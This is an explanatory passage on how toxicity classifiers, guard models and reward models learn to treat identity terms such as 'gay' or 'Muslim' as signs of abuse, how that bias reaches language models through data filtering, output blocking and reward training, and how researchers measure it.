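# Identity-Term Shortcuts in Safety Classifiers That Filter and Reward AI Outputs

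## Classifiers that judge text, and where AI systems use them

A toxicity classifier is a model that scores how likely readers are to judge a text rude, hateful or otherwise abusive. Websites use these classifiers to moderate comments. AI developers use them to choose a language model's training data, to block some of its outputs, and to decide which of its answers training should reinforce. Such classifiers sometimes treat the mention of a group of people as a sign of abuse. In *Conversation—AI*, a set of slides from the Alphabet unit Jigsaw, Lucy Vasserman reports that a naively trained classifier gave the sentence "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today" a toxicity score of 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1. A plain definition of the word "Muslim" scored 0.46.

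On a comment page, this mistake removes someone's comment, which a moderator can restore. The consequences are more serious when the same classifier shapes a generator, meaning a language model whose training data or outputs the classifier filters, or which learns from the classifier's scores. The mistake can then change what the model writes for all its users, without leaving a deleted comment that someone could appeal.

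### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

Perspective API is a free classifier that Jigsaw runs as a web service. According to its documentation, the score it gives a comment is the likelihood that a reader would perceive the comment as toxic. A reader will therefore very probably see a comment that scores 0.9 as toxic, but that comment is not necessarily worse than one that scores 0.6.

Somebody has to choose a threshold score above which the software flags a text. Coral Project's *Toxic Comments*, a help page for a commenting system that uses Perspective, gives a default of 0.8. A commenter whose text scores above the threshold gets a warning and a chance to rewrite it. If the new version is still above the threshold, the system withholds it until a moderator decides. The film festival announcement, which scored 0.82, would have triggered the warning.

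A false positive is an acceptable text that the classifier flags as harmful, and a false negative is a harmful text that it doesn't flag. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives, and lowering it does the opposite. In a tutorial for Google's machine-learning library TensorFlow, "I am a lesbian" has a toxicity score of 0.51 and "I am a man" a score of 0.2. A threshold of 0.5 flags only the first sentence. Raising it to 0.7 removes that false positive, but the classifier then also misses every insult that scores between 0.5 and 0.7.

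Overall accuracy doesn't show which kind of error a system makes. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, tested several language models as moderators on the same items, about half of which were harmful. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the benign items and missed 8% of the harmful ones, while OLMo-2-7B flagged 10% of the benign items and missed 54% of the harmful ones. A developer who picked OLMo for its low false positive rate would get a moderator that labels most items "safe".

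Both error rates also depend on who labelled the test texts. The error analysis in *GLiGuard* (2026), a paper on a small guard model, attributes a notable portion of the model's apparent false positives to texts that the benchmark had arguably mislabelled as safe. Other false positives were real errors. The model sometimes flagged ordinary questions about family gatherings or romantic interest because it treated mentions of a sensitive subject as endorsements of harm.

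A classifier's errors affect people differently depending on how a site uses the score. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) imagine a classifier that scores every comment containing "gay" above the threshold. If a site deletes flagged comments, it becomes harder to discuss topics where people would naturally use the word. If the site instead holds all comments for review and sorts them by score, it might review those comments first and publish them sooner.

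### Toxicity classifiers, guard models and reward models

A toxicity classifier learns from labelled comments rather than hand-written rules. Dixon and colleagues trained theirs on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, which human raters had marked as toxic or not. The classifier can learn any feature that distinguishes the toxic comments from the others in the training data, including features that have nothing to do with abuse. These models are often small and need little compute, which makes them practical for scoring a very large corpus.

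A guard model is a language model that developers have trained or prompted to label another model's prompts or outputs as safe or unsafe. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma are well-known examples. Guard models usually cover more than rudeness. The categories in *GLiGuard*, for example, include misinformation and child safety. Some guard models also take a written policy as part of their input, so an operator can change the definition of harm without retraining. Hartmann and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bye Bye Perspective API* that this flexibility has a drawback, because whoever writes the prompt now controls the definition, and people seldom keep careful track of prompt versions.

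A reward model scores a generator's responses, and training adjusts the generator to increase those scores. Usually, people compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one, and the reward model learns to give the preferred response a higher score. The scores have no natural zero or threshold, so only the differences between them matter. Each score combines everything the raters cared about, including helpfulness, tone and offensiveness. A reward model is defined by its use, so a toxicity classifier can serve as one if a developer rewards the generator for lowering the toxicity score.

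### Where a judge acts on a generator

The earliest use of these classifiers is in filtering training data. A developer scores each document and drops those above a threshold before training starts. Google and DeepMind have reported doing this with Perspective, according to Hartmann and colleagues, and Cohere has described a related pipeline. In a Tech Brew interview, *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer*, Vasserman warned that developers can easily filter too much. Some groups attract so much harassment online that removing the toxic text also removes much of the text that mentions them, and the resulting model may be unable to talk about them. Even a classifier that made no mistakes would cause some of this loss, and one that flags harmless mentions of these groups adds to it.

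A judge can also steer the choice of words while the generator is writing. A language model writes one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one), and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. A steering method alters those probabilities before the choice. DExperts, for example, uses two helper models, one trained on toxic text and one on non-toxic text. At each step it takes the generator's raw score for a token and adds a multiple of the difference between the helpers' scores:

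adjusted score = generator's score + α × (non-toxic helper's score − toxic helper's score)

The number α sets the strength of the steering. Tokens to which the toxic helper assigns high probability become less likely. If a group's name appears mostly in the toxic helper's training text, that name becomes less likely too, even in a harmless sentence.

Blocking is the last stage, in which a guard model or toxicity classifier reads the finished response. If it flags the response, the user gets a refusal or a replacement. Blocking doesn't change the generator's parameters, so an operator who finds a bad pattern of false positives can fix it the same day by swapping the filter, while a developer who finds the same pattern in a training filter has to retrain the generator.

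The remaining place is reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and score. The generator writes a response, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm adjusts the generator's parameters so that high-scoring kinds of response become more probable and low-scoring kinds less so. This repeats over a great many prompts. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, so training maximises, on average,

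r(x, y) − β × (drift from the starting model)

where r(x, y) is the reward for response y to prompt x, and β sets the price of drifting. The generator gets no explanation along with the score. If responses that name a group score a little lower for no good reason, training pushes the generator away from naming it.

Classifier errors that a filter's threshold would hide still affect rewards. AlgorithmWatch's *Automated moderation tool from Google* reports that Perspective rated "As a Black woman, I agree with the previous comment" 32% likely to be toxic, but only 3% when "French man" replaced "Black woman". A filter with a threshold of 0.7 would let both sentences through. If a developer instead sets the reward at 1 minus the toxicity score, the first sentence earns 0.68 and the second 0.97, and reinforcement learning favors the output with the higher reward.

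### Loss and perplexity

To find out whether filtering has damaged a generator, researchers need a measure of how well it predicts a given kind of text. They take a real text and look up the probability that the model gave to each token, given the tokens before it. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token i | earlier tokens)

where N is the number of tokens. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. Take a text of three tokens to which a model gave probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The loss is about 1.39 and the perplexity is 4, so on average the model was as unsure as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower is better for both.

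Perplexity measures only how well a model predicts text, so a model trained on a lot of hateful text can have low perplexity on it. Comparing the same model's perplexity before and after some treatment, on different kinds of text, is usually more informative. If filtering raises perplexity on texts that mention gay people and leaves it nearly unchanged on other texts, the model has become worse at predicting text on that subject in particular.

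Training a classifier also works by reducing a loss. For a single text, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gave to the correct label. The film festival sentence's score of 0.82 leaves a probability of 0.18 for the correct label, "not toxic", so the loss is about 1.71. A score of 0.1 would have given a loss of about 0.11.

### Perspective API and the Civil Comments dataset

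Much of the evidence comes from one classifier and one dataset, and Jigsaw helped produce both. Jigsaw launched the classifier, Perspective, in 2017 to help publishers moderate their comment sections. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and will probably make someone leave the conversation. Because this definition concerns a comment's effect on a conversation, it covers plenty of text that isn't hateful and can miss a politely worded argument for excluding a group. Perspective scores text in 18 languages and has separate scores for attributes including insults, threats, profanity and attacks on identity.

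AI developers adopted Perspective for a purpose its makers had not planned. Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have all used it to help evaluate their models' outputs and reduce harmful training data, Vasserman told Tech Brew. The standard test was RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings that tend to provoke toxic continuations. A developer has the model complete them and sends the completions to Perspective for scoring. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 research papers that used or studied Perspective, including 61 that used it to grade language models and 29 that used it to filter training data.

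The Civil Comments dataset began as the archive of a commenting plugin that ran on about 50 English-language news sites from 2015 to 2017. When the plugin's makers shut it down, they made the public comments available to researchers, and Jigsaw paid for labels. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) introduced the labeled dataset of 1.8 million comments, about 8% of them toxic. The raters followed Perspective's guidelines, so the dataset and the classifier define toxicity the same way. Each label is the fraction of raters who called the comment toxic. According to the TensorFlow catalogue, raters did not see the comment being replied to, so they had to judge sarcasm and rebuttals without that context.

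The dataset is especially useful here because it has a second set of labels. For about 450,000 of the comments, raters also recorded which genders, religions, ethnicities, sexual orientations and disabilities the text referred to, so researchers can compare a classifier's errors on comments about different groups. These labels cover phrases such as "same-sex marriage", which a search for a fixed list of identity terms could miss. The subset is not a random sample, because Borkan and colleagues used a model to preselect some comments so that raters would often see mentions of identity.

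Perspective closes on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes the closure to evolving AI capabilities and falling demand for a standalone tool. It offers users no help moving to another service.

Hartmann and colleagues argue that the closure shows how much researchers had come to depend on a tool they did not control. Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time without giving its versions public identifiers, so toxicity scores from different years were never strictly comparable. Outsiders could show that Perspective scored some groups' language too harshly, but they could not trace the cause because Jigsaw had not published who its raters were or what instructions they had followed. Perspective was also often used to filter a language model's training data and then to grade the same model, so its mistakes could look like good results.

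Hartmann and colleagues have saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million snippets from 77 datasets, so later researchers can recheck old findings. But nobody will be able to use Perspective to score new text, including the output of future models. For new evaluations, the team recommends human labels where possible, or open classifiers with fixed versions. The most widely used open alternative, Detoxify, was trained on Jigsaw's own competition datasets, so it keeps the same definition of toxicity. Hartmann and colleagues' position paper does not test replacements. They also concede that Perspective's faults are unusually well documented because Jigsaw published so much about it, and that closed competitors may be no better.

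## What an identity-term shortcut is and how a classifier learns one

An identity term is a word or phrase that names a group of people, such as "women", "Muslim" or "deaf". An identity-term shortcut is a classifier's use of such a term as evidence of harm when the term does not affect whether the text is harmful. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Perot and colleagues, 2018) reports that its baseline classifier gave "Some people are gay" a 98% probability of being toxic, and "Some people are straight" 2%. Neither sentence insults anyone, and they differ in only one word, so that word must account for the gap.

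This definition describes what the classifier relies on. Dixon and colleagues define a related idea, identity term bias, by performance. A model has this bias if it performs better on comments containing some identity terms than on comments containing others. A shortcut usually produces such a gap, but other things can too.

### Necessary words and sufficient words

A classifier can't simply ignore identity terms. "I hate women" is hate speech and "I hate oranges" isn't, and only the noun differs. Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022), in *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers*, use this pair to separate two ways in which a word can matter to a verdict:

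necessity = P(replacing the word reverses the verdict | the text has the word and the verdict is "hateful")

sufficiency = P(inserting the word makes the verdict "hateful" | the text lacks the word and the verdict is "not hateful")

For a good hate speech classifier, "women" should have fairly high necessity in "I hate women", because hate speech needs a group as its target, but low sufficiency, because naming women is not hateful. Balkır and colleagues estimate both numbers by blanking out parts of a sentence and having a language model fill the gaps. They train that model only on harmless text, because otherwise it might fill the gaps around "women" with abuse, which the classifier would be right to flag.

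A classifier has an identity-term shortcut when an identity term's sufficiency is too high, meaning that the term alone is too often enough to trigger a flag. If the term's necessity is too low, the classifier has a different fault. It reacts to hostility whatever the target, and may flag "I really can't stand cauliflower".

### Dialect, reclaimed slurs and rates of attack

Dialect bias differs from the identity-term shortcut in that it depends on how a text is written rather than whom it mentions. In *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025), toxic-bert, a widely used open classifier, scored African American English texts on average 1.8 times as high for toxicity and 8.8 times as high for "identity hate" as Standard American English texts. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found a similar problem in reward models, which were 4% less accurate on average at matching human preferences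 when the texts were in African American Language. Dialect bias can affect a text that names no group, so swapping one group's name for another would not reveal it.

A reclaimed slur is an insult that members of the insulted group have adopted for themselves, as a sign of pride or friendship. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, found that the guard model WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use of three slurs in their test set. WildGuard ignored the context, but slurs are often hostile, so it is reasonable to treat them as evidence of harm unless the context shows otherwise. This reasoning does not apply to the word "Muslim", which is not hostile in itself.

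The two errors may still have a common origin. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) discusses results from HateCheck, a suite of short test sentences. Four classifiers correctly classified only about 18% to 40% of the harmless reclaimed slurs, but almost all of the harmless swearing, such as "That's a great fucking idea". Sabadin and colleagues attribute the difference to training data that contained plenty of friendly swearing and little friendly use of slurs.

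"Queer" can be classed as a slur or as an identity term. HateCheck puts "We fought hard for queer rights" under reclaimed slurs, while Dixon and colleagues list "queer" as an identity term. *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (2024), which uses statements containing reclaimed slurs, notes that the status of such a word varies with the speaker and the observer. When "queer" names the group, as in the HateCheck sentence, a classifier that flags the sentence because of the word is taking the shortcut.

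Real differences in how often people attack each group can also look like a shortcut. *Empirical Analysis of Multi-Task Learning for Reducing Identity Bias* (Vaidya, Mai and Ning, 2019) reports that in the Civil Comments data, about 19.7% of comments that mention Black people are toxic, compared with 19.0% for gay or lesbian people and 5.6% for Christians. A perfect classifier would therefore flag comments that mention Black people about three and a half times as often as comments that mention Christians.

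False positives are better evidence of a shortcut, but they can also mislead. Harmless comments about an often attacked group may be more likely to quote abuse or argue about it, and such comments are hard to classify whichever group they concern. This can produce a composition effect, which is a gap in error rates caused by the kinds of text collected about each group rather than by the identity term.

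### Where the identity changes the meaning

Sometimes the group a sentence names determines whether it is an insult. Garg and colleagues give the example of "That's so gay" and "That's so straight". People use the first as an insult but hardly ever use the second that way, so a classifier that scores them differently is correct. Garg and colleagues call such pairs asymmetric counterfactuals, and warn that forcing equal scores on them can harm the more vulnerable group. The word "gay" is evidence of an insult in "That's so gay" but not in "Some people are gay", so a list of forbidden words isn't enough to determine whether a classifier is taking the shortcut in a given sentence.

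"You are so smart for a woman" is harder to classify because it contains a compliment and no hostile word, yet it insults women by implying that they are usually less clever. "You are so smart for a five-year-old" would be praise. *Towards Procedural Fairness* (Nejadgholi, Balkır and colleagues, 2022) uses the sentence about women to show that a text can be toxic without negative sentiment, and pairs it with "Muslims are grieving", which is negative but not abusive. A classifier with a shortcut for "woman" might correctly flag the first sentence just because it contains that word, and only harmless sentences about women would expose the shortcut.

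A high score can also have more than one explanation. In *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience* (2022), a study of which words drive a classifier's scores, the sentence "This is disrespectful to gay and all other people" gets a toxicity probability of 0.85. The speaker is defending gay people, but "disrespectful" could be raising the score as well as "gay". Separating the two effects would require scoring a second version of the sentence that names another group.

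### How sampling ties a term to abuse

People who abuse a group tend to name it, and in some datasets few other people mention it. Borkan and colleagues list three possible sources of the resulting bias: the mix of people who use the site, the labellers' prejudices, and the way researchers choose which items to label.

The way training examples are selected can make the imbalance much worse. *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation* (Kennedy, Jin and colleagues, 2020) explains that hate speech is rare on most sites, so researchers often search for it by keyword or collect it where it is common. The paper's own training data came from Gab, a social network popular with the far right, and from the white supremacist forum Stormfront. Such posts give a classifier few examples of the word "Muslim" in harmless contexts, such as a wedding announcement.

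Wikipedia's discussion pages are a much milder source, but Dixon and colleagues found the imbalance there too. They counted how often each identity term occurred in toxic comments and in comments overall. The last column of the table below uses their counts to estimate what share of the comments containing each term are toxic. The estimate is the ratio of the two frequencies multiplied by 9.6%, the toxic share of their test set.

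| Term | In toxic comments | In all comments | Estimated toxic share of comments with the term |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.50% | 58% |
| queer | 0.30% | 0.06% | 48% |
| homosexual | 0.80% | 0.20% | 38% |
| lesbian | 0.10% | 0.04% | 24% |
| transgender | 0.04% | 0.02% | 19% |
| muslim | 0.20% | 0.10% | 19% |
| white | 0.90% | 0.70% | 12% |
| islam | 0.10% | 0.08% | 12% |
| black | 0.70% | 0.60% | 11% |
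| feminist | 0.05% | 0.05% | 10% |
| atheist | 0.09% | 0.10% | 9% |
| heterosexual | 0.02% | 0.03% | 6% |
| bisexual | 0.01% | 0.03% | 3% |

The imbalance is large for "gay", "queer" and "homosexual", and nearly absent for "black" and "feminist". The figures for rare terms are unreliable. In a training set with about 12,000 toxic comments, 0.04% of them is about five comments, so a few insults could have produced the doubling for "transgender".

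This example, with round numbers close to those for "gay", shows how much an identity term can help a classifier predict toxicity. Of 100,000 comments, 10% are toxic. The term occurs in 3% of the 10,000 toxic comments, which is 300, and in 0.2% of the 90,000 benign ones, which is 180. So 480 comments contain the term, and 300 of those, or 62.5%, are toxic, compared with 10% of all comments.

A classifier whose only input is whether the term is present minimises its loss by giving all 480 comments a score of 0.625. At a threshold of 0.5, it flags them all, including the 180 benign ones. That is 120 fewer errors than if it flagged none and missed the 300 toxic comments, so training favours the shortcut.

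### How labelling adds to it

Annotators can strengthen the association by misjudging how members of a group talk among themselves. Sabadin and colleagues review two studies by Maarten Sap and colleagues, from 2019 and 2022. In the first, labels in widely used hate speech datasets correlated with markers of African American English. Telling annotators a tweet's likely dialect made them significantly less likely to call it offensive. In the second, annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic.

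These findings are about dialect, but the same mistakes can create an identity-term shortcut, because people often name their own group when they talk among themselves. If annotators in the worked example wrongly mark 60 of the 180 benign comments as toxic, the term appears with a "toxic" label in 360 of 480 cases, or 75%. More data labeled the same way would not help, since it would contain the same mistakes. And if the same annotators labeled the test set, a classifier that repeats their errors will look accurate.

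Hiring annotators from the group concerned has limits as a remedy, because members of a group can disagree with one another. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, asked Black, LGBTQIA+ and women annotators to judge posts containing slurs against their own communities. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance), was 0.06 for the n-word, 0.15 for the f-word and 0.21 for the b-word. The study had only 21 annotators, and slurs are unusually contentious, so in-group annotators would presumably agree much more about a sentence like "I am a gay man". For reclaimed language, though, there may be no single correct label for a classifier to learn.

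### Why training does not correct the shortcut

A real classifier reads the whole comment, so it could learn to tell an insult from a harmless mention. Dixon and colleagues say that their models were capable of using context, but that with too little data they had "no error signal" that would require it. The 180 benign comments in the worked example do penalise the crudest rule, "flag anything with the term". But they make up only 0.18% of the training set, and many rules can classify them correctly without real understanding.

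One such rule is to flag the term unless the comment also contains certain other words. There is a hint of this in the study of salient words, which grouped 487 test comments that mention "gay" by the words that most influenced the classifier. Some clusters consisted of non-toxic comments in which words like "homosexual", "sexuality" or "LGBT" were also among the five most influential. A classifier that made an exception for such words would do well on comments by encyclopaedia editors discussing an article. But it would still flag "I am a gay man", which early versions of Dixon and colleagues' classifier scored as far too toxic.

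The rule that developers want and the rule with the shortcut can fit the labels about equally well, so the labels don't show which one the developers meant. Kennedy and colleagues came close to demonstrating this with BERT, a language model that researchers often adapt into a classifier. They trained one version normally on the Gab posts and another with a penalty for relying on any of 25 identity terms. On held-out Gab posts, the two had similar F1 scores (a combined measure of misses and false alarms), 67.9 for the normal version and 66.7 for the penalised one. The difference was well within the variation between training runs, so the Gab data alone gave no reason to prefer the penalised version. But on New York Times articles containing the terms, the penalised version was right 90.1% of the time and the normal one 77.8%.

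Ordinary training also seems to teach a classifier the features that the better rule needs. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) retrained only the last layer of normally trained classifiers, using data in which the misleading feature no longer predicted the label. In one of their datasets, Civil Comments, the misleading feature was the mention of a group. The retrained classifiers did about as well on their worst subgroup as classifiers trained throughout with methods designed for the problem. The networks had already learned the useful information, but their last layers had weighted it badly. Because the learned features can support more than one workable rule, one remedy trains several output layers to disagree with one another.

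Some of the association may also predate the labelled data, because BERT first learns from a large body of general text. Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024), in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, found that the share of toxic mentions in the labelled comments explained more of the final bias than BERT's earlier associations did. Yet removing every labelled comment with an identity term reduced the bias only in models that had not learned from general text first. Their normally trained classifier labelled the single word "gay" as toxic. They suggest that BERT had already learned from the web how often people use the word as an insult. If so, deleting the skewed examples isn't enough, and the classifier also needs to learn from harmless comments that contain identity terms.

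### Evidence from inside classifiers

A classifier doesn't necessarily use a shortcut just because lopsided counts in its training data make that shortcut useful. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, tested whether classifiers use such shortcuts on a task where a model judges whether one sentence contradicts or follows from another. They started with ten surface cues that predicted the labels in the training data. They then used a language model to edit each cue out of real examples while keeping the meaning, and checked whether the classifier's prediction changed. BERT relied on nine of the ten cues, while RoBERTa, a close relative trained on the same examples, relied on six.

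Kennedy and colleagues measured how much each word contributed to BERT's hate speech classifications. They masked a word and recorded how far the "hate" score fell, then repeated this with many different surrounding words so that the result wouldn't depend on one particular sentence. Slurs ranked highest, as they should, but the twenty most influential words also included "jews", "muslim", "mosques", "mexican" and "homosexuality".

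Kennedy and colleagues tested the Gab-trained BERT on 12,500 New York Times articles that contained the 25 identity terms but no hate speech outside quotations. The classifier wrongly flagged about 22% of them. One false positive was a sentence about African politics that described ethnic hatred as "black against black".

Nejadgholi and colleagues examined a RoBERTa classifier trained on Civil Comments with a loss function meant to reduce identity bias. The model converts each text into a list of numbers, its internal representation, before scoring it. The researchers wrote sentences of the form "They are ___" with adjectives of a chosen emotional tone, and averaged the representations of 50 sentences at a time to get directions that represent that tone. They then shifted the representations of 1,000 random tweets slightly in each direction and counted how often the toxicity score rose. The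 score rose for 87% of the tweets on average with very negative adjectives, and for none with positive ones.

The pattern did not hold when the names of certain groups replaced "They". For gay people, Muslims and Black people, positive adjectives raised the toxicity score too, so adding "Black people are wonderful" to a conversation would make the classifier more likely to call it toxic. For women, the score changed as it should. For disabled people, even very negative adjectives did not raise the score, which suggests that the classifier would miss real abuse. The test counts how often the score rises, not by how much, and uses only one sentence pattern, so it cannot show which of these sentences a filter would block. It does show that the shortcut remained after training intended to remove it.

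### The objection that the term is real evidence

Comments that mention a group are toxic more often than comments that mention none. In *Reading Between the Demographic Lines*, Reichert, Qiu and Bayrooti (2019) report rates of 14.9% and 6.8% in Civil Comments. A statistician might therefore defend the classifier for using information that makes it more accurate. Zhao, Zhang and Hopfgartner (2021), in *SS-BERT*, add that identity terms can be essential to a correct verdict, and object to remedies that simply teach a model to give those terms less weight.

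Kennedy and colleagues' results support Zhao and colleagues on that point. When they deleted the 25 terms from the Gab data, accuracy on the news articles rose to 89.8%, but the share of hateful posts that BERT caught fell from 66.8% to 60.1%. A classifier will miss some attacks if the word naming the target is removed. This is a reason to let the term be necessary for some hateful labels, but the shortcut is treating it as sufficient for one.

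A bigger problem with the statistical defence is that the regularity depends on the collection of text in which it was measured. Suppose a developer uses the classifier from the worked example to filter 100,000 web documents, of which 1% are toxic. Even if the term's frequency within toxic text and within benign text is unchanged, it now occurs in 30 toxic documents and 198 benign ones. The probability that a document with the term is toxic drops from 62.5% to about 13%. A classifier that still scores these documents at 0.625 will discard 198 benign documents to catch 30 toxic ones. The news articles contained almost no hate speech, so nearly everything the shortcut contributed there was error.

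Even on the original comments, the 62.5% is the wrong figure for judging a comment, because it is the probability that a comment is toxic given only that it contains the term. A classifier also has the rest of the comment. When the full comment is "Some people are gay", the behaviour of other commenters who used the word is not relevant.

Classifiers' mistakes also don't closely match the true rate of toxic comments about each group, as they would if classifiers simply applied those rates. Vaidya and colleagues found the highest false positive rates for comments about gay, Muslim, Jewish and Black people. White people are not on that list, even though comments about them in the same data are toxic more often (17.8%) than comments about Muslims (14.9%) or Jews (10.3%). Both "white" and "black" are everyday colour words, so that use probably doesn't explain why "white" would be a weaker cue.

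## How reliance on identity terms is measured

A group's high false positive rate can come from an identity-term shortcut or from the kinds of text people write about that group. Researchers use two kinds of measures. One compares a classifier's errors on texts about different groups. The other changes only the group named in a text and records how the score changes. A classifier can do well on one and badly on the other.

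### Error rates on text about each group

The simplest measure is a false positive rate for one group. It is the share of acceptable texts about group i that the classifier flags:

FPR(i) = P(flagged | acceptable, refers to group i)

Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2025), in *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, divide this by the rate for the whole test set and call the ratio speech suppression:

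speech suppression(i) = FPR(i) / FPR(all acceptable texts)

Proebsting and colleagues prefer a ratio to a difference because a difference can look trivial when both rates are low. If a filter flags 2% of acceptable texts about deaf people and 1% of all acceptable texts, the difference is one percentage point but the ratio is 2. For services that return scores instead of flags, they divide the median score of acceptable texts about the group by the median score of all acceptable texts.

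The ratio doesn't show how strict a filter is, since a filter that flags everything has a ratio of 1 for every group. It is therefore informative only alongside the underlying rate. It also leaves out false negatives, because Proebsting and colleagues were studying the suppression of acceptable speech. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) covers both kinds of error with a criterion called equalized odds. It requires that acceptable texts have the same chance of being flagged for every group, and that harmful texts do too. A perfect classifier always satisfies this, even if some groups attract far more abuse than others.

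An older summary measure, from Dixon and colleagues, adds up the gaps between a classifier's overall error rate and its error rate for each identity term. The false positive equality difference is Σ |FPR − FPR(i)|, where FPR is the overall false positive rate and FPR(i) is the rate for term i. False negatives have a matching sum. A longer list of terms tends to give a larger total, so these sums are comparable only between tests that use the same list.

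All of these measures require identifying which texts refer to which group. Proebsting and colleagues tagged several datasets with word lists from Wikipedia, after removing words with other common uses, such as "black". They checked the method against human labels on 445,293 comments and reported 98% accuracy for disability. But only 5,522 of those comments concerned disability, so a tagger that never applied the label would have been right 98.8% of the time. The 98% figure therefore doesn't show that the word list finds most comments about disabled people.

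The measures also depend on labels for which texts are acceptable, and those labels can be less accurate for some groups than for others. Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026), in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, used a language model, GPT-5-mini, to label a test set for hate speech detectors. On texts that already had human labels, its F1 score was 0.959 for texts about Christians but only 0.754 for texts about Asian people. Its most common error was to label a text hateful when humans had not. The text is then not counted as acceptable, so a classifier that wrongly flags it is scored as correct.

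### Measures that need no threshold

A false positive rate holds for one threshold only, and sites choose different ones. Borkan and colleagues avoid this problem with measures based on the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 1 means that the classifier puts every such pair in the right order, and 0.5 is what random scores would give. For each group, Borkan and colleagues separate the comments that mention it (the subgroup) from all the others (the background) and calculate three AUCs:

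| Measure | Toxic comments from | Harmless comments from | A low value means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | subgroup | subgroup | The classifier confuses toxic and harmless comments about the group |
| BPSN AUC | background | subgroup | Harmless comments about the group outscore toxic comments about other things |
| BNSP AUC | subgroup | background | Toxic comments about the group score below harmless comments about other things |

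BPSN stands for "background positive, subgroup negative", where "positive" means toxic. If its value is low, any threshold that catches most of the toxic background comments will also flag many harmless comments about the group. A low BNSP value points to false negatives instead.

Borkan and colleagues used these measures to compare the first version of Perspective's toxicity model with a later one. Their first test set had 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic, generated from templates with 50 identity terms. For "homosexual", the first version's BPSN AUC was 0.43, so a harmless sentence containing the word scored higher than a toxic sentence without it more often than not. The subgroup AUC was 0.98, so the model nearly always scored a toxic sentence above a harmless one when both contained "homosexual", but it scored both kinds too high.

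Jigsaw trained the later version with extra harmless examples for some identity terms. That version's BPSN AUC was 0.91 for "homosexual". The BPSN AUC rose from 0.57 to 0.84 for "gay" and from 0.67 to 0.98 for "lesbian".

The improvement was smaller on real comments and mostly limited to those under 100 characters, where the bias had been worst and where Jigsaw had added most of its examples. Across comments of all lengths, the two versions differed much less. Even among short comments, results did not improve for Black or Asian people, for whom Jigsaw had added no harmless examples.

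An AUC can also miss a shift in scores that is too small to put toxic and harmless comments in the wrong order. For this, Borkan and colleagues compare harmless comments with other harmless comments:

negative average equality gap = 1/2 − P(a harmless background comment outscores a harmless comment about the group)

A value of 0 means that neither kind tends to score higher, and 0.5 means that harmless comments about the group always score higher. For "gay" in the template sentences, the gap fell only from 0.48 to 0.47 between the two versions, so the later model still gave the harmless sentence with "gay" the higher score in about 97% of pairs.

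### How the mix of texts changes error rates

None of these measures explains why a group's error rate is high. Suppose a classifier flags 30% of acceptable argumentative texts and 2% of other acceptable texts, whichever group they name. Argumentative texts make up 20% of the acceptable texts about one group and 5% of the rest. The false positive rates are then:

- for the group: 0.20 × 30% + 0.80 × 2% = 7.6%
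- for the rest: 0.05 × 30% + 0.95 × 2% = 3.4%

This classifier ignores identity terms, yet it wrongly flags texts about the group more than twice as often as other texts. If texts about the group make up a tenth of all acceptable texts, the overall rate is 3.8% and the speech suppression ratio is 2. The whole gap is a composition effect. The numbers are invented, but the pattern is plausible, since Proebsting and colleagues found that the comments that several moderation services wrongly flagged were often argumentative.

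The mix of texts can also hide a shortcut. If the shares are reversed, 5% of the texts about the group and 20% of the rest are argumentative. The classifier now has a shortcut and flags 35% of the argumentative texts about the group and 6% of the calm ones. The group's false positive rate is 7.5%, close to the 7.6% for the rest, although the classifier flags calm texts about the group three times as often as other calm texts.

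Comparing otherwise similar texts would expose both problems, but a researcher has to know which features to match. Proebsting and colleagues fitted regressions that controlled for text length, whether the text contained a slur or slang term, and dataset type, but not for tone or subject.

Hardt and colleagues proved that a test using only the group, the correct label and the classifier's score can't always determine whether the score uses group membership, even with more data of the same kind. They describe two situations. In the first, the score is X + A, where X is evidence about the correct label and A is +1 for one group and −1 for the other, so group membership directly changes the score. In the second, the score is a single relevant feature, such as wealth in a loan decision, and the groups differ in how much of it they have. They choose the probabilities so that each combination of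 group, correct label and score has the same probability in both situations. Such a test must therefore give the same result for both scores, though only the first uses group membership.

### Changing only the identity term

A more direct way to find out whether a word affects a score is to change the word. Garg and colleagues measure the effect with the counterfactual token fairness gap. For a text x, it is

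gap(x) = average of |f(x) − f(x′)| over all x′ in Φ(x)

where f is the classifier's score and Φ(x) is the set of texts made by swapping the identity term in x for others on a list. The gap for a dataset is the average over all texts that contain a listed term.

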